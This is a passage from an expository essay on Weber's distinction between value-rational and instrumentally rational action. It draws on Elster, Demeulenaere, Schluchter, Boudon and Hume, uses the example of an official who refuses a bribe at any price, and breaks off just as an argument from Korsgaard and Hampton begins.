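# Axiological and Instrumental Rationality: Can Acting on Unconditional Values Be Rational?

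## What it means to call an action rational

Instrumental rationality means choosing the means that best serve the ends one has, given one's beliefs. Axiological rationality, or value rationality, is the rationality that some theorists attribute to acting on a value held for its own sake. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) drew the distinction in *Economy and Society*, where he listed both among four types of action. Sociologists, economists and philosophers still disagree over whether an act done on principle, regardless of its consequences, should be called rational.

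A developer offers a town planning official money to approve a building that breaks the rules, and she refuses. He doubles the sum, then multiplies it by a hundred. He points out that nobody would ever know, and that a colleague will sign the papers anyway, so her refusal won't stop the building. She still refuses, and tells him that no sum would change her mind. She understands the situation, could use the money, believes what he says about the colleague, and isn't afraid of getting caught.

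One onlooker will call the official's refusal irrational because she gives up a fortune and achieves nothing, while another will call it rational because she knows exactly what she is doing and why. They may disagree about the official, or they may just be using the word "rational" differently.

### Explaining an act and judging it

In the explanatory sense, calling an action rational means that we can see why the agent did it, given what she wanted and believed, and could perhaps have predicted it. In the evaluative sense, it means that the agent had good enough reasons to do it. According to *What is the value of rationality, and why does it matter?* (Oxford University Press, 2017), most philosophers used to assume that the evaluative sense was the central one, and that thinking rationally meant thinking as one should.

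Expected utility theory can be used both to prescribe decisions and to describe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* presents it as an account of how people should make decisions, while classical economics often uses it as an account of how they do. The philosopher Johanna Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes two normative uses. A theory may guide an agent who is still deciding, or it may let a third party judge the decision afterwards, and it can be good for one purpose and bad for the other. If people are poor at estimating probabilities and utilities, they may choose better by following rules of thumb than by trying to calculate expected utility, even though expected utility remains the right standard for judging their choices. The official therefore cannot be faulted merely because she never calculated anything.

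Explaining actions and judging whether they are rational still depend on each other. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that we can make sense of what other people say and do only by assuming that they are largely rational. Weber suggested analysing a panic on the stock exchange by first working out what investors would have done without the panic, then attributing the difference to emotion. In *Rationality, economy, and society*, the social theorist Jon Elster (2000) points out that this method can miss irrational influences when they cancel out. In an example he takes from the economist Kip Viscusi, smokers and non-smokers both exaggerate the dangers of smoking, but smokers also play the dangers down to suit themselves. Smokers end up with more accurate beliefs, but not more rational ones. An act can therefore match what a rational agent would have done without being rational, because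 its rationality depends on how it came about. The official's refusal would have looked the same to an onlooker if she had refused because the developer frightened her.

### The standard model

Elster also set out what he took to be the standard account of rational action in economics and the disciplines that follow it. An act is rational if it is the best means of satisfying the agent's desires, given her beliefs. This condition alone is too weak, because it would count as rational someone who sticks a pin through a doll in the belief that this is the best way to kill an enemy. So the agent's beliefs must also fit the information she has, and she must have gathered the right amount of it. A driver in a hurry in a strange city should perhaps stop to buy a map, while a doctor who keeps ordering tests may lose the patient before treatment begins.

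Under these conditions, an agent's desires and beliefs must both support an act and cause it in the right way. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that he loses his hold. His desire and belief supported loosening his hold and caused it to happen, but he never chose to do it. In this model, desires may also affect how much information an agent collects, since more is worth knowing when more is at stake, but they may not shape her beliefs directly, as in wishful thinking.

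The official meets these conditions. She wants not to sell her decisions, she believes that the money is a bribe, and the developer has left little room for doubt. If the envelope had held an ordinary application fee and she had returned it without reading the covering letter, she would have failed the test because she was careless with evidence, not because of her principle. The model does not restrict what people may want. Elster remarks that even the wish to kill may be immoral without being irrational. The model does not require self-interest either. A person who concludes that, all things considered, she ought to do the unselfish thing, and then gives in to weakness of will, is both self-interested and irrational. By the same reasoning, an official who thinks she ought to refuse the bribe but keeps it is irrational.

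The model treats actions as means, however, and the official's refusal does not look like a means to anything. Elster notes that Weber thought of desires as goals, results that the agent tries to bring about, whereas modern economists think of them as preferences, a ranking of the available options. The official's desire fits the model badly as a goal, because no further result depends on her refusing. It fits easily as a preference, because refusing is at the top of her ranking and she chooses it. But emotions and values can all go into a ranking, and behaviour that springs from them is then as rational as ordinary consumer choice, provided the ranking is consistent. Elster saw this problem but thought that values like the official's could still be distinguished by the absolute priority they take over everything else.

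### Expected utility

Where an agent does not know what her act will lead to, decision theorists replace "the best means" with a sum. List the states the world might be in, S₁ to Sₘ. The act A leads to one outcome in each, O₁ to Oₘ. Write p for the probability of a state and u for the utility of an outcome. The expected utility of the act is then

EU(A) = p(S₁) × u(O₁) + p(S₂) × u(O₂) + … + p(Sₘ) × u(Oₘ)

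and the theory requires the agent to choose an act for which this total is highest. Thoma works the sum for a person who is wondering whether to spend a year living on a boat. The year is worth 200 if the boat turns out seaworthy and 20 if it doesn't, and staying at home is worth 100 either way. If the chances are even, the boat comes to 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, which beats 100, so she should go. With these utilities the boat stays ahead as long as the chance that it is seaworthy exceeds four in nine.

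### Two senses of "utility"

It is less clear what the 200, the 20 and the 100 measure. For the early utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, utility was pleasure and the absence of pain. Later writers broadened this to a person's welfare, or how well off she is. We can call this utility as interest. Economists also use the word in a technical sense, in which one thing has greater utility for a person than another if and only if she prefers it, whatever her motives. The numbers then represent only her ranking, not her welfare. We can call this utility as representation. It rests on a set of theorems, the best known by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944). If a person's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, there is a utility function such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher.

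The philosopher John Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, thinks that the double meaning of "utility" has done damage. Economists tend to assume that a thing is better for a person if and only if she prefers it, and he suspects that having one word for both encourages them. He would stop using "utility" for a person's good. The economist Amartya Sen made a related complaint in "Rational Fools" (1977), in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). Economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, sum up her idea of what should be done and describe what she actually chooses, and Sen wrote that anybody who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

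If utility means interest, then saying that the official "does not maximise utility" means that she would be better off with the money, which seems true. A psychological hedonist, who believes that people ultimately pursue only their own pleasure, would answer that she must expect to feel worse if she accepts it. But *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of lecture notes, points out that this is a claim about human psychology that needs evidence. It is easy to imagine exceptions, such as a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades.

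If utility represents preferences, the charge that the official failed to maximise utility means something different. Either she ranks taking the money above refusing it and refuses anyway, or her preferences violate the axioms and she has no utility function to maximise. Neither charge follows from the fact that she is poorer than she might have been. On this view, as Thoma explains, the instruction to maximise expected utility amounts to an instruction to have coherent preferences. Some theorists take a middle position, on which utility is a real psychological quantity, the strength of a desire. For them, the complaint would have to be that she wanted the money more than she wanted to refuse it, and nothing in the story suggests that.

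Whether an action counts as rational also depends on what the utilities attach to. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of Emily, who cannot decide between a red mug and a blue one, takes the red more or less at random, and then turns down an offer of £1 to swap it for the blue one. If only mugs and money have utility for her, no assignment of numbers makes sense of her choices. They do make sense if she also minds giving up something that is already hers. Similarly, "having the money" and "having the money from selling a decision" can be different outcomes for the official, with different utilities.

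The notes also contain what seems the most useful question for anyone who calls the official irrational: is the fault in her beliefs, her goals, or the way she combines them? If the complaint is only that she is worse off, the fault must be in her goals, since she serves them well. That is a claim about what she ought to want, and it needs its own argument.

### Unconditional values

An unconditional value (some writers say "categorical") is one that agents treat as binding whatever they lose or achieve by acting on it. An official who would refuse a bribe of a million but accept fifty million holds her value only conditionally, because her refusal depends on how much she would give up. An official who aimed to minimize corruption in the town might take one bribe if that somehow stopped five colleagues from taking theirs. The official in the example would still refuse, because her value is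 that she does not sell decisions.

Even if she holds to this, she still has to use judgement and evidence to decide whether a Christmas hamper counts as a bribe. The definition describes only her attitude, so it leaves open whether the value deserves the standing she gives it.

### Five notions of rationality

In *Are there many types of rationality?*, the sociologist Pierre Demeulenaere (2014) counted five notions of rationality in the social sciences and asked what justifies calling each of them rationality. The official easily satisfies some of these notions but barely satisfies one.

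The weakest sense of rationality requires only that the agent's intention cause the act. As a counterexample, Demeulenaere cites a study, reported by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in which parole judges unknowingly became more severe as they got hungrier. The official meets this requirement, assuming that an unnoticed dislike of the developer didn't cause the act.

A more demanding notion of rationality requires consistent preferences. On this notion, which Demeulenaere calls the official position of neoclassical economics, preferences themselves lie outside the scope of reason and only their order matters: whoever prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. An official who refused a small bribe, took a middling one and refused a large one would violate this requirement. She would prefer refusing to the large sum, the large sum to the middling one, and the middling one to refusing,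 so her preferences would be circular. An official who refuses every bribe has consistent preferences, with refusing first and the sums after it from largest to smallest. Whether a utility function can represent that order is a harder question.

An action can also be called rational because it uses fitting means. This criterion is clear, since experience can show whether a means works, and Demeulenaere credits Weber with seeing that it implies no economic motive. But it is hard to apply to the official's refusal. If her end is to stop the building, refusing is useless and she knows it. If her end is not to sell decisions, refusing is itself the end, so she meets the criterion only in the sense that she had no choice of means to get wrong.

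Demeulenaere considers the efficient pursuit of self-interest the most widespread notion of rationality and the least self-evident. He objects that its defenders waver between two views of what people want. Sometimes they suppose that everybody wants much the same things, such as more wealth. Costs and benefits then have a definite content, and the official does not count as rational. At other times they allow that preferences differ, as those of smokers and non-smokers do. A benefit is then whatever a person pursues, so "she maximises her benefit" is close to a tautology, and the official counts as rational along with everybody else.

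One defence is that the theory only describes how people typically behave, without judging it. Demeulenaere replies that in that case the word "rational" adds nothing and theorists would do better to drop it. He traces the judgement to the positivist view that values cannot be rational, because no description of the facts supports them, while the pursuit of interest is simply human nature. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, who was ambivalent on the point, conceded that a description of facts cannot support an interest any more than it can support a value. If that is right, the argument against the rationality of the official's principle applies equally to the developer's greed.

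The last notion extends rationality to the choice of ends, so that a person can be right or wrong about what to value. The idea is old in philosophy but rare in social science, where the French sociologist Raymond Boudon argued for bringing it back. On this view, whether the official acts rationally depends on whether there is a sound case for never selling a decision, and on what would make such a case sound. Demeulenaere is sympathetic, but he points out that evidence can settle disputes about means, while nothing equally clear settles disputes about norms.

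Whether acting on an unconditional value can be rational is therefore several questions, and a person could answer yes to one and no to another. Does refusing at any price violate some requirement of consistency, so that no utility function could represent the official's preferences? Does saying that she holds the value explain her refusal, or only redescribe it? Could she have reasons for holding it at any price that people with no stake in the matter would also accept? If so, would the same test also approve of another official who, just as sincerely and whatever she is offered, refuses permits to every member of a religion she despises?

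## Weber's four types of action

The vocabulary for these questions comes from a few pages near the beginning of *Economy and Society*, which Weber left unfinished at his death. The pages read like working notes, and Minner (2020), in *Rationality, Normativity, and Emotions*, finds contradictions in them. Much of the later disagreement over value rationality comes from what Weber wrote there and how translators rendered it.

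### The definitions

Weber counted as action any behaviour to which the agent attaches a meaning, including deliberately doing nothing. The official acts when she leaves the developer's envelope lying on her desk. Her action is social because she takes account of what the developer is trying to do. Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), an English translation of the book's first part, distinguished four types of social action:

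- Instrumentally rational action (*zweckrational*): the agent forms expectations about how things and other people will behave, and uses them as conditions or means for reaching ends that she has chosen rationally.
- Value-rational action (*wertrational*): the agent consciously believes that some ethical, aesthetic, religious or other way of behaving is valuable for its own sake, and acts on that belief whatever her prospects of success.
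- Affectual action: the agent's emotions or state of feeling determine what she does.
- Traditional action: the agent does what long practice has made habitual.

An instrumentally rational agent weighs the means against the end, the end against the side effects, and the possible ends against each other. The developer may well weigh the price of the bribe against what the building will earn, consider what a scandal would do to him, and ask whether a smaller building that needs no bribe would serve him better.

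In Weber's German, a value-rational agent believes in the *unconditional* value of a way of behaving. The 1947 translators wrote "absolute value", and Minner's wording, adapted from a 2019 translation, has "unconditional and intrinsic value". The 1968 translation that Elster quotes drops the adjective and has only "value for its own sake". An official who cares about honesty for its own sake but would give it up for fifty million fits the 1968 wording well enough, but not Weber's German.

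The sociologist Talcott Parsons, who edited the 1947 translation, thought that this absoluteness was the key to the distinction. On his reading, a value-rational agent serves a single absolute value whatever she must sacrifice for it, while an instrumentally rational agent has several values and limits her devotion to each by what she would sacrifice of the others. Parsons also noticed that later in the book Weber used "value-rational" for any system of ultimate ends, absolute or qualified, and "instrumentally rational" for the choice of means. Writers who disagree about value rationality may therefore be relying on different parts of Weber's book.

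### Demands that the agent thinks binding

In his comments on the definitions, Weber wrote that value-rational agents may act from duty or a sense of honour, for the sake of beauty, because their religion calls them, out of loyalty to a person, or for a "cause" of any kind. In each case the agent feels obliged to meet a command or demand, and Weber reserved the term "value-rational" for people who treat the demand as unconditional. He thought people act this way only to a fairly slight extent, but often enough to justify a separate type.

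The list does not specify what the demands require, and the agent only has to believe that they bind her. Weber said that sociology deals with the meaning people attach to their own actions, and leaves the "correct" meaning to other disciplines. An official who refuses permits to every member of a religion he despises therefore also acts value-rationally, provided he believes his own creed commands it. Weber meant the category to cover such cases, because he wanted it to explain conduct.

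The subject matter of an action does not settle its type either. In *Max Weber's Types of Rationality*, the sociologist Stephen Kalberg (1980) explains that Weber saw sacrifice or prayer to win a god's favour as an exchange. Weber thought the worshipper's reasoning had the same form as that of a modern businessman looking for the cheapest route to a profit. He was arguing against French anthropologists who thought that people had acquired rationality only with the Enlightenment. On Kalberg's reading, all four types describe capacities that people have had in every period, even though the values they act on differ greatly.

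Minner objects to the name "value rationality" because most of Weber's examples concern duties rather than values. Values come in degrees, whereas a person either meets a duty or fails to. An official can be more or less helpful to applicants, but she can only keep or break a duty never to sell a decision. This may be part of why the official's principle seems so rigid when the developer tries to bargain over it.

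Weber used the example of a civil servant who arrives at the office at the same time every day. He attributed this partly to habit and partly to self-interest, since lateness would have unpleasant consequences. But he thought the civil servant would usually also find it abhorrent to neglect his duty, which is to some degree an absolute value for him.

He also argued that rules people follow purely out of self-interest are generally less stable than rules they follow from habit, which are less stable than rules they consider binding. This is plausible, because if staff in the official's department refused bribes only for fear of being caught, the developer could corrupt them by assuring them that nobody would ever know.

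### Feeling and habit

Weber wrote that the point of both affectual and value-rational action lies in the action itself and not in some further result. People who act from feeling may be satisfying an urge for revenge or sensual pleasure, devoting themselves to a person or an ideal, or working off tension. Weber added that it makes no difference how sordid or sublime the feeling is.

Weber distinguished value-rational from affectual action by two marks: the value-rational agent has consciously formulated the value she acts on, and she plans her conduct consistently in the light of it. If the official is so insulted by the bribe that she throws the envelope at the developer without thinking, her action is affectual. If she refuses on a principle that she could state and that she applies equally to envelopes, free dinners and a summer job for her nephew, her refusal is value-rational, even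 if she is just as angry. Elster adds that a person in a passion may fail to notice what she is risking, while a value-rational person may know exactly what she is risking and not let it affect her decision.

Weber allowed for cases in between. A person who releases an emotion consciously is usually on the way to one of the two rational types. Minner thinks Weber concedes too little. He argues that emotions already contain evaluations, so that to feel indignant at something is to see it as an unjustified wrong. The official's indignation and her principle would then express the same judgement, and Minner concludes that rational, normative and emotional action are a single type. His point counts against treating emotion as just a discharge of tension. But Weber's two marks still apply. An official who is indignant at an envelope on Monday and happily accepts a holiday from the same developer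 on Friday has made a judgement, perhaps a correct one, without having a principle.

Habit is further from value rationality. Weber thought that much traditional behaviour is an almost automatic response to a familiar stimulus and hardly counts as meaningful action. After thirty years in the planning office, the official may return envelopes as automatically as other people lock their front doors. But if a new colleague asks why she bothers, and she answers that the office has always been honest and ought to stay that way, she is now upholding the custom deliberately. Weber said that in such cases traditional action shades into value-rational action.

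Weber did not expect to find many pure examples of any type. He thought people are usually only half aware of the meaning of what they do, and act mostly from impulse or habit. He compared his types to a physicist's calculation of how a reaction would go in a perfect vacuum. These "ideal types," as he called them, are useful because they are clear, and an investigator can ask how far a real action departs from them.

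### Combining the types

Most real actions mix the types. Weber described two ways an agent may deal with competing ends. She may let her values decide between them and be instrumentally rational only in choosing the means. For example, an official who thinks it her duty to treat applicants equally may calculate how to store their files so that nobody can tamper with them. The agent may instead take her wants as given, rank them by urgency and satisfy as many as she can in that order. Weber identified this with the economists' principle of marginal utility. He regarded action with no relation to fundamental values as a limiting case.

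Revenge shows how many combinations are possible. Weber listed it among the affectual actions, and when he discussed a man who aims a gun at somebody in revenge, Weber called the act affectually determined and "thus in a certain sense irrational". Elster points out that the same act, harming someone who has harmed you, can have at least five different explanations:

- A man who has just suffered an insult hits out in anger. His revenge is purely emotional.
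- A man feels no anger and acknowledges no duty, but retaliates so that people will think twice before harming him again. His revenge is purely instrumental.
- A man belongs to a society with blood feuds, where avenging an insult to his sister is an unconditional duty. The culprit has fled, so he has to track him down with great ingenuity. His end is value-rational and his choice of means is instrumentally rational.
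- A man hates his enemy for personal reasons that no code of honour endorses, and plans his revenge just as carefully. Here instrumental rationality serves an emotion.
- A man has a duty to take revenge and the culprit is standing in front of him. With nothing to plan, he acts in a purely value-rational way.

An observer who saw only the blow could not tell these men apart. One way to distinguish them is to ask what would remove each man's reason to strike. The man who wants to deter future attacks has no reason to strike if he can prevent them more easily in another way. The feuding brother would still have his duty even if nobody were ever going to insult his family again. The same question separates the official from a colleague who turns down bribes to protect her career, since only the colleague would lose her reason to refuse if the payment were untraceable.

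Elster further distinguishes two kinds of value-rational action. Some values, such as "Turn the other cheek", require only behaviour under the agent's immediate control, so acting on them takes no instrumental reasoning. Others, such as the duty of revenge, require circumstances that the agent may first have to bring about. The official's principle is of the first kind, since she only has to refuse. If she also thought it her duty to bring corrupt developers to justice, she would need evidence, witnesses and cunning, but her conduct would be just as value-rational.

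Elster also complains that Weber leaves out action that is both unselfish and instrumentally rational. A donor who gives to whichever charity will do the most good with the money acts this way. In one passage, Weber repeatedly contrasts self-interested instrumental action with unselfish value-rational action, as if there were nothing else. Weber's definitions allow for unselfish instrumental action, but Elster knows of no place where Weber discusses it.

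### "Always irrational"

Weber wrote that value rationality is always irrational from the standpoint of instrumental rationality, and that it becomes more irrational the more absolute the agent makes her value. His reason was that the more unconditionally she devotes herself to a value, the less the consequences of her action influence her.

The argument follows from the definitions. An instrumentally rational agent weighs ends against each other and against side effects. An agent with an absolute value refuses to weigh that value, so by this standard she leaves out something she should have considered. The more values she treats as absolute, the more she leaves out, and if she treats every passing scruple that way, she has hardly anything left to weigh.

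But the remark explicitly applies only from one standpoint. Earlier in the chapter, Weber explained that he called emotional conduct irrational only from the point of view of rationally pursuing a given end. He never said that this was the only point of view, and he continued to call value-rational action "rational". Elster goes further and classifies value-rational behaviour as irrational without qualification.

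It also matters what disregarding consequences means. In the 1947 translation, the agent is less "influenced by considerations of the consequences", while in the 2019 version that Minner quotes, her action "reflects" on them less. The official has thought about the consequences thoroughly but doesn't let them decide the matter. A critic would therefore be wrong to say that she hasn't thought about them. It is true that she has given them no weight, but a critic who objects to this must explain why she should have given them some.

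The sociologist Christian Etzrodt's *Advanced Modern Versions of Max Weber's Action Concepts* (2005) helps explain how a clear-headed person could do this. Drawing on Parsons and the German sociologist Richard Münch, it contrasts two people who hold the same moral value. One expects to feel guilty if she violates it, and will keep to it until she would lose more by doing so than the guilt would hurt her. The other treats her value as what Immanuel Kant called a categorical imperative, a command that holds in all circumstances. She decides once whether to accept it and doesn't reopen the question in each new case.

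An official who weighed his guilt against the money might well give way if the developer multiplied his offer by a hundred, because that much money could make up for a lot of guilt. An official who had settled the matter years before would have no new decision to make. Etzrodt's contrast shows that a person may ignore the size of an offer without being inattentive or confused, but it leaves open whether it was rational to settle the matter in that way.

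### Ranking the types by what the agent considers

Several scholars have tried to find a single principle behind Weber's four types. The best-known attempt is by the German sociologist Wolfgang Schluchter, who ordered them in 1979 by how much the agent takes into account. Etzrodt sets out Schluchter's scheme as follows.

| Type of action | Means | Ends | Values | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
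| Instrumentally rational | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Value-rational | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Affectual | yes | yes | no | no |
| Traditional | yes | no | no | no |

Weber's four types of action differ in how much the person acting considers. A person acting from habit considers only how she does things. Each higher type adds one consideration, and in instrumentally rational action, the highest, she considers everything. In value-rational action, the next highest, she considers everything except the consequences.

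Rainer Döbert argued that Schluchter's scheme relies too heavily on an essay Weber published in 1913 and neglects the changes he made in *Economy and Society*. It also implies that people acting on emotion weigh means and ends, which Döbert took to be the distinguishing feature of instrumental rationality. Etzrodt agrees and concludes that the scheme fails.

The objection seems right about affectual action in its pure form. A man who lashes out in anger isn't choosing means, and Elster would say that one who plans his revenge is combining two types. The objection is weaker against the row for value-rational action, because Weber described value-rational agents as planning their conduct consistently, and Parsons agreed that they may look for efficient means. The top row is questionable for a different reason: Weber said that an instrumentally rational agent may simply take her wants as given,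 in which case she need not consult any values. Döbert's own table leaves values out of that row.

Other schemes rank the types differently or not at all. Klaus Allerbeck classified behaviour by whether it has a motive, whether the agent intends something by it, and whether she weighs means and ends. He left some cells of his table blank because he thought Weber had excluded habit and emotion from rationality for different reasons. Etzrodt himself classifies action by whether the agent chooses consciously and whether the value of what she does lies in its results. Instrumentally rational and value-rational agents both choose consciously, and differ only in that the value-rational agent finds the value in something other than the results.

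Whether the official is as rational as the developer depends on how rationality is measured. In Schluchter's scheme, an action is more rational the more things the agent lets count, so she ranks one step below him. Etzrodt's scheme is based on conscious choice, so they rank equally. Weber's text gives some support to both. His "always irrational" remark fits Schluchter's ranking, and his decision to call both types of action rational fits Etzrodt's table. Neither scheme shows that consequences ought to count for the official, since Schluchter's only classifies her as leaving them out.

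### Conviction and responsibility

Weber drew a similar contrast in "Politics as a Vocation", a lecture he gave in Munich in 1919. Someone who follows an ethics of conviction does what is right and leaves the outcome to God, or to the other people involved. Someone who follows an ethics of responsibility holds herself answerable for the foreseeable results of her actions, including those that arise from other people's predictable failings.

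Minner links the two ethics to the two kinds of rational action. He argues that Weber was wrong to suggest that only instrumentally rational agents pursue goals, since a person who resolves not to cheat also has a goal. He thinks the two kinds of action differ instead in how people reason about what to do. In consequentialist reasoning, which he finds in instrumental rationality and the ethics of responsibility, people look for the action with the best results. In non-consequentialist reasoning, which he finds in value rationality and the ethics of conviction, they follow certain rules whatever the results.

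The official fits the ethics of conviction fairly well. She does not consider herself responsible for the colleague who will sign the papers. If she followed an ethics of responsibility, she would have to ask whether it was enough to refuse the money and go back to work, when she could instead pretend to accept it and go to the police.

Instrumental rationality matches the ethics of responsibility less closely. The developer is instrumentally rational, but he does not follow an ethics of responsibility, because he holds himself answerable to nobody. The responsible politician Weber described also calculates, but he serves a cause and takes responsibility for what serving it does to others. Weber denied that the two ethics were simply opposed. He admired the mature politician who feels responsible for consequences and nevertheless reaches a point at which he says, like Martin Luther, that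 he can do no other. The official's refusal to sell decisions could be such a point, if she otherwise decides by weighing consequences.

### Formal and substantive rationality

Weber's "formal" and "substantive" rationality differ from his instrumental and value-rational types of action, though readers can easily confuse them. Weber encouraged the confusion by often writing "rational" without specifying which kind he meant, as Kalberg found when he examined Weber's uses of the word.

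Elster insists on separating Weber's distinction between instrumental and value rationality, which applies to the actions of individuals, from his distinction between formal and substantive rationality, which applies to economic, legal and administrative systems. A system is formally rational if people can calculate and predict how it will work, as with capital accounting in a business, or a court that decides only by clear, general features of the facts. It is substantively rational if it aims systematically at some outcome, such as a particular distribution of goods. A planning department that judges every application by published rules on height and drainage is formally rational. If it bends those rules to get more cheap housing built, it moves towards substantive rationality.

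Elster gives a good reason for separating substantive rationality from value rationality, though both involve values. A substantively rational system is judged by its consequences, which the value-rational individual disregards. The department that bends its rules for the sake of housing is looking at results, which the official disregards when she refuses the bribe. Some scholars do connect the two kinds of rationality. Bezes, Billows and colleagues (2021), in *Introduction. For a sociology of rationalization*, cite the sociologist Rogers Brubaker as having shown such a connection.

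Bezes and colleagues describe how formal and substantive demands can conflict within a single field. Lawyers work to make the law more coherent and abstract, while people outside the profession press for results they consider just or useful. Weber found the same tension in music. Western musicians rationalised harmony by dividing the octave into fixed intervals, but piano makers also had to produce an instrument that fit into middle-class homes in northern Europe.

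The two distinctions are still connected through the people who staff institutions. Formal rules have no effect unless officials apply them, and Elster points out that officials may do so for either kind of reason. Some are attached to their duty, which is value-rational. Others are thinking of promotion and the penalties for misconduct, which is instrumentally rational. The department could run by the same rules in both cases, but officials of the second kind might stop following them if a developer found a way round the penalties.

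### Could ultimate values have reasons behind them?

Weber clearly thought that a person could act rationally on an ultimate value once she held it. It is much less clear whether he thought she could have reasons for holding that value rather than another. If she could not, "rational" in "value-rational" would refer only to how clearly and consistently she acts on a value she chose without reasons. Scholars call this the decisionist reading of Weber.

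The decisionist reading of Weber rests mainly on "Science as a Vocation", a lecture he published in 1919. In it he argued that science cannot tell people how to live. It can tell someone what means her end requires and what side effects to expect, and it can help her see which ultimate position her conduct commits her to. But spheres of value such as politics, art and religion conflict in ways that no scientific argument can resolve, and each person has to choose which to serve. A decisionist concludes that every value ultimately rests only on a decision. On this view, the official can explain what her principle demands and show that she has applied it consistently, but she can give no reason why anyone else should share it.

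The French sociologist Raymond Boudon rejected this reading. In *The Present Relevance of Max Weber's Wertrationalität* (1997), he calls value rationality possibly one of the most difficult concepts Weber introduced. He thinks the historian Wolfgang Mommsen and the scholar Eugène Fleischmann went too far. They seem to take Friedrich Nietzsche's influence on Weber, and Weber's wish to keep science free of value judgements, as showing that Weber considered values irrational.

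Neither fact is enough to support the conclusion. To get from "science cannot prove that selling decisions is wrong" to "there is no reason to think it wrong", a decisionist must assume that only empirical science supplies reasons. Weber's opening chapter makes it doubtful that he believed this. He contrasted the empirical sciences of action with jurisprudence, logic, ethics and aesthetics, which aim to establish what is "true" or "valid". Sociologists cannot show by observation that an argument is logically valid, but nobody concludes from this that accepting a valid argument is a bare decision. If ethics belongs with logic, a person may have reasons for her values that sociologists cannot assess.

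This evidence has limits too. Weber called these disciplines "dogmatic", a word German lawyers use for working out what an existing body of law implies. He may have meant that moral philosophers take certain norms for granted and draw out the consequences, which a decisionist could accept. Another passage in the chapter is harder for Boudon to explain. Weber wrote that observers often cannot fully understand other people's ultimate values and must sometimes just accept them as given. He gave the examples of extreme religious zeal and a fanatical belief in the rights of man. Weber was discussing how to understand values, not whether they can be justified. Still, if he had thought that believers in the rights of man had reasons any careful person could follow, he would presumably have expected outsiders to grasp those reasons as they grasp a calculation.

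Nietzsche's influence is also harder to interpret than either side suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber*, Weber agreed with Nietzsche that people could no longer appeal to a universal moral law of reason, as Kant had, but not that they should therefore create their own values at will. He was looking for a kind of freedom that was not arbitrary, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any decision is as good as any other. But a person might avoid arbitrariness just by being clear and consistent and accepting the consequences of her choice. If the official did this, she would show that she is serious, but she would give the developer no reason to agree with her.

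Weber's account of the spheres of value can be read in a similar way. Bezes and colleagues argue that he saw the conflict between the spheres as a result of history, not as part of the human condition. On their reading, law, politics, business and private life had become separate fields, each with its own standards. If so, a person may have excellent reasons within a field. An official who sells decisions has stopped doing what a planning office is for, and anyone who understands planning offices can see this, including the developer. But reasons within a field cannot settle a conflict between fields, for instance if the bribe would pay for an operation that the official's brother needs.

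The decisionist reading therefore seems most plausible for conflicts between ultimate values, and least plausible as a general claim that values aren't based on reasons. Boudon is right that Weber could demand value-free science without accepting that general claim. But Weber never explained what a good reason for an ultimate value would look like, and Boudon had to go well beyond him to build his own theory of axiological rationality.

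## Whether instrumental rationality can stand alone

Many philosophers and economists think the axiological rationality Boudon was looking for does not exist. In their view, people can reason about means but not about what they ultimately want. The official wants not to sell her decisions, the developer wants his building, and neither can be right or wrong to want it. If so, instrumental rationality is the only kind that actions can have, and Weber should not have called value-rational action rational.

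### Reason as a judge of means

The best-known statement of this view is the philosopher David Hume's. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", and that it is not against reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's own finger. Bertrand Russell, in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954), took "reason" to mean choosing the right means to an end you wish to achieve, and added that it "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends". The economist Herbert Simon, in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), called reason "a gun for hire", usable for good goals or bad ones.

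The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) sets out Hume's argument that desires and intentions can't be reasonable or unreasonable. Hume held that we use reason to discover what is true and false. Beliefs can be true or false because they represent the world, but desires and intentions don't represent anything. Reasoning can at most correct a false belief behind a desire. If the official refused the money only because she thought the notes were forged, the developer could take her to a bank, but if she refuses because she does not sell decisions, he has no false belief to correct.

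In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argued that we soon run out of reasons for our ends. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants that, he will say that sickness is painful. But he can give no reason for hating pain, and it would be odd to call him irrational for that.

The view has attractions besides the one Demeulenaere pointed to, that experience can show whether a means works. It is easy to see why a person who wants an end would care about the means to it, while a reason unconnected with anything she wants might not move her. Joseph Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, rejects the view but suggests why it appeals. Those who think that the physical sciences can explain everything find it hard to say where values fit, and reasoning about means seems less problematic to them. Other animals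 also pursue goals without being able to ask whether the goals are worth pursuing, which makes reasoning about means look like a separate and more basic ability.

Hume's argument does not support even Russell and Simon's view that reason at least guides people to the right means, because an intention to take the wrong road is no more true or false than an intention to destroy the world. Hume accepted this. On his account, a driver who takes the wrong road to Memphis has an unreasonable belief about the road, but not an unreasonable intention. He also said that it is not contrary to reason for people to prefer what they admit is the lesser good. Many scholars therefore read him as a sceptic about all practical reason, including reasoning from ends to means. If his argument works, it defeats the rule that people should take the means to their ends, as well as every other rule of practical reason.

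### The argument from the means-end rule

Two American philosophers turned this difficulty into an argument against the instrumental view. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008; first published 1997), Christine Korsgaard complains that most philosophers accept the means-end rule without asking what gives it authority. Even Kant, who thought that some requirements of reason hold whatever we want, wrote that rules of the form "if you want this, do that" needed "no special discussion". In *The Authority of Reason* (1998), Jean Hampton argues that nobody can make sense of instrumental reasons without the kind of objective authority that instrumentalists hoped to avoid.

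Suppose the developer gives up on bribery and decides to apply for permission properly. He knows that he must file his drawings by Friday, and they are lying on his desk. On Friday he still intends to build, still knows what he has to do, and refuses to do it. When a friend objects, he replies that he has never cared about being instrumentally rational. The argument that Korsgaard and Hampton support runs as follows:

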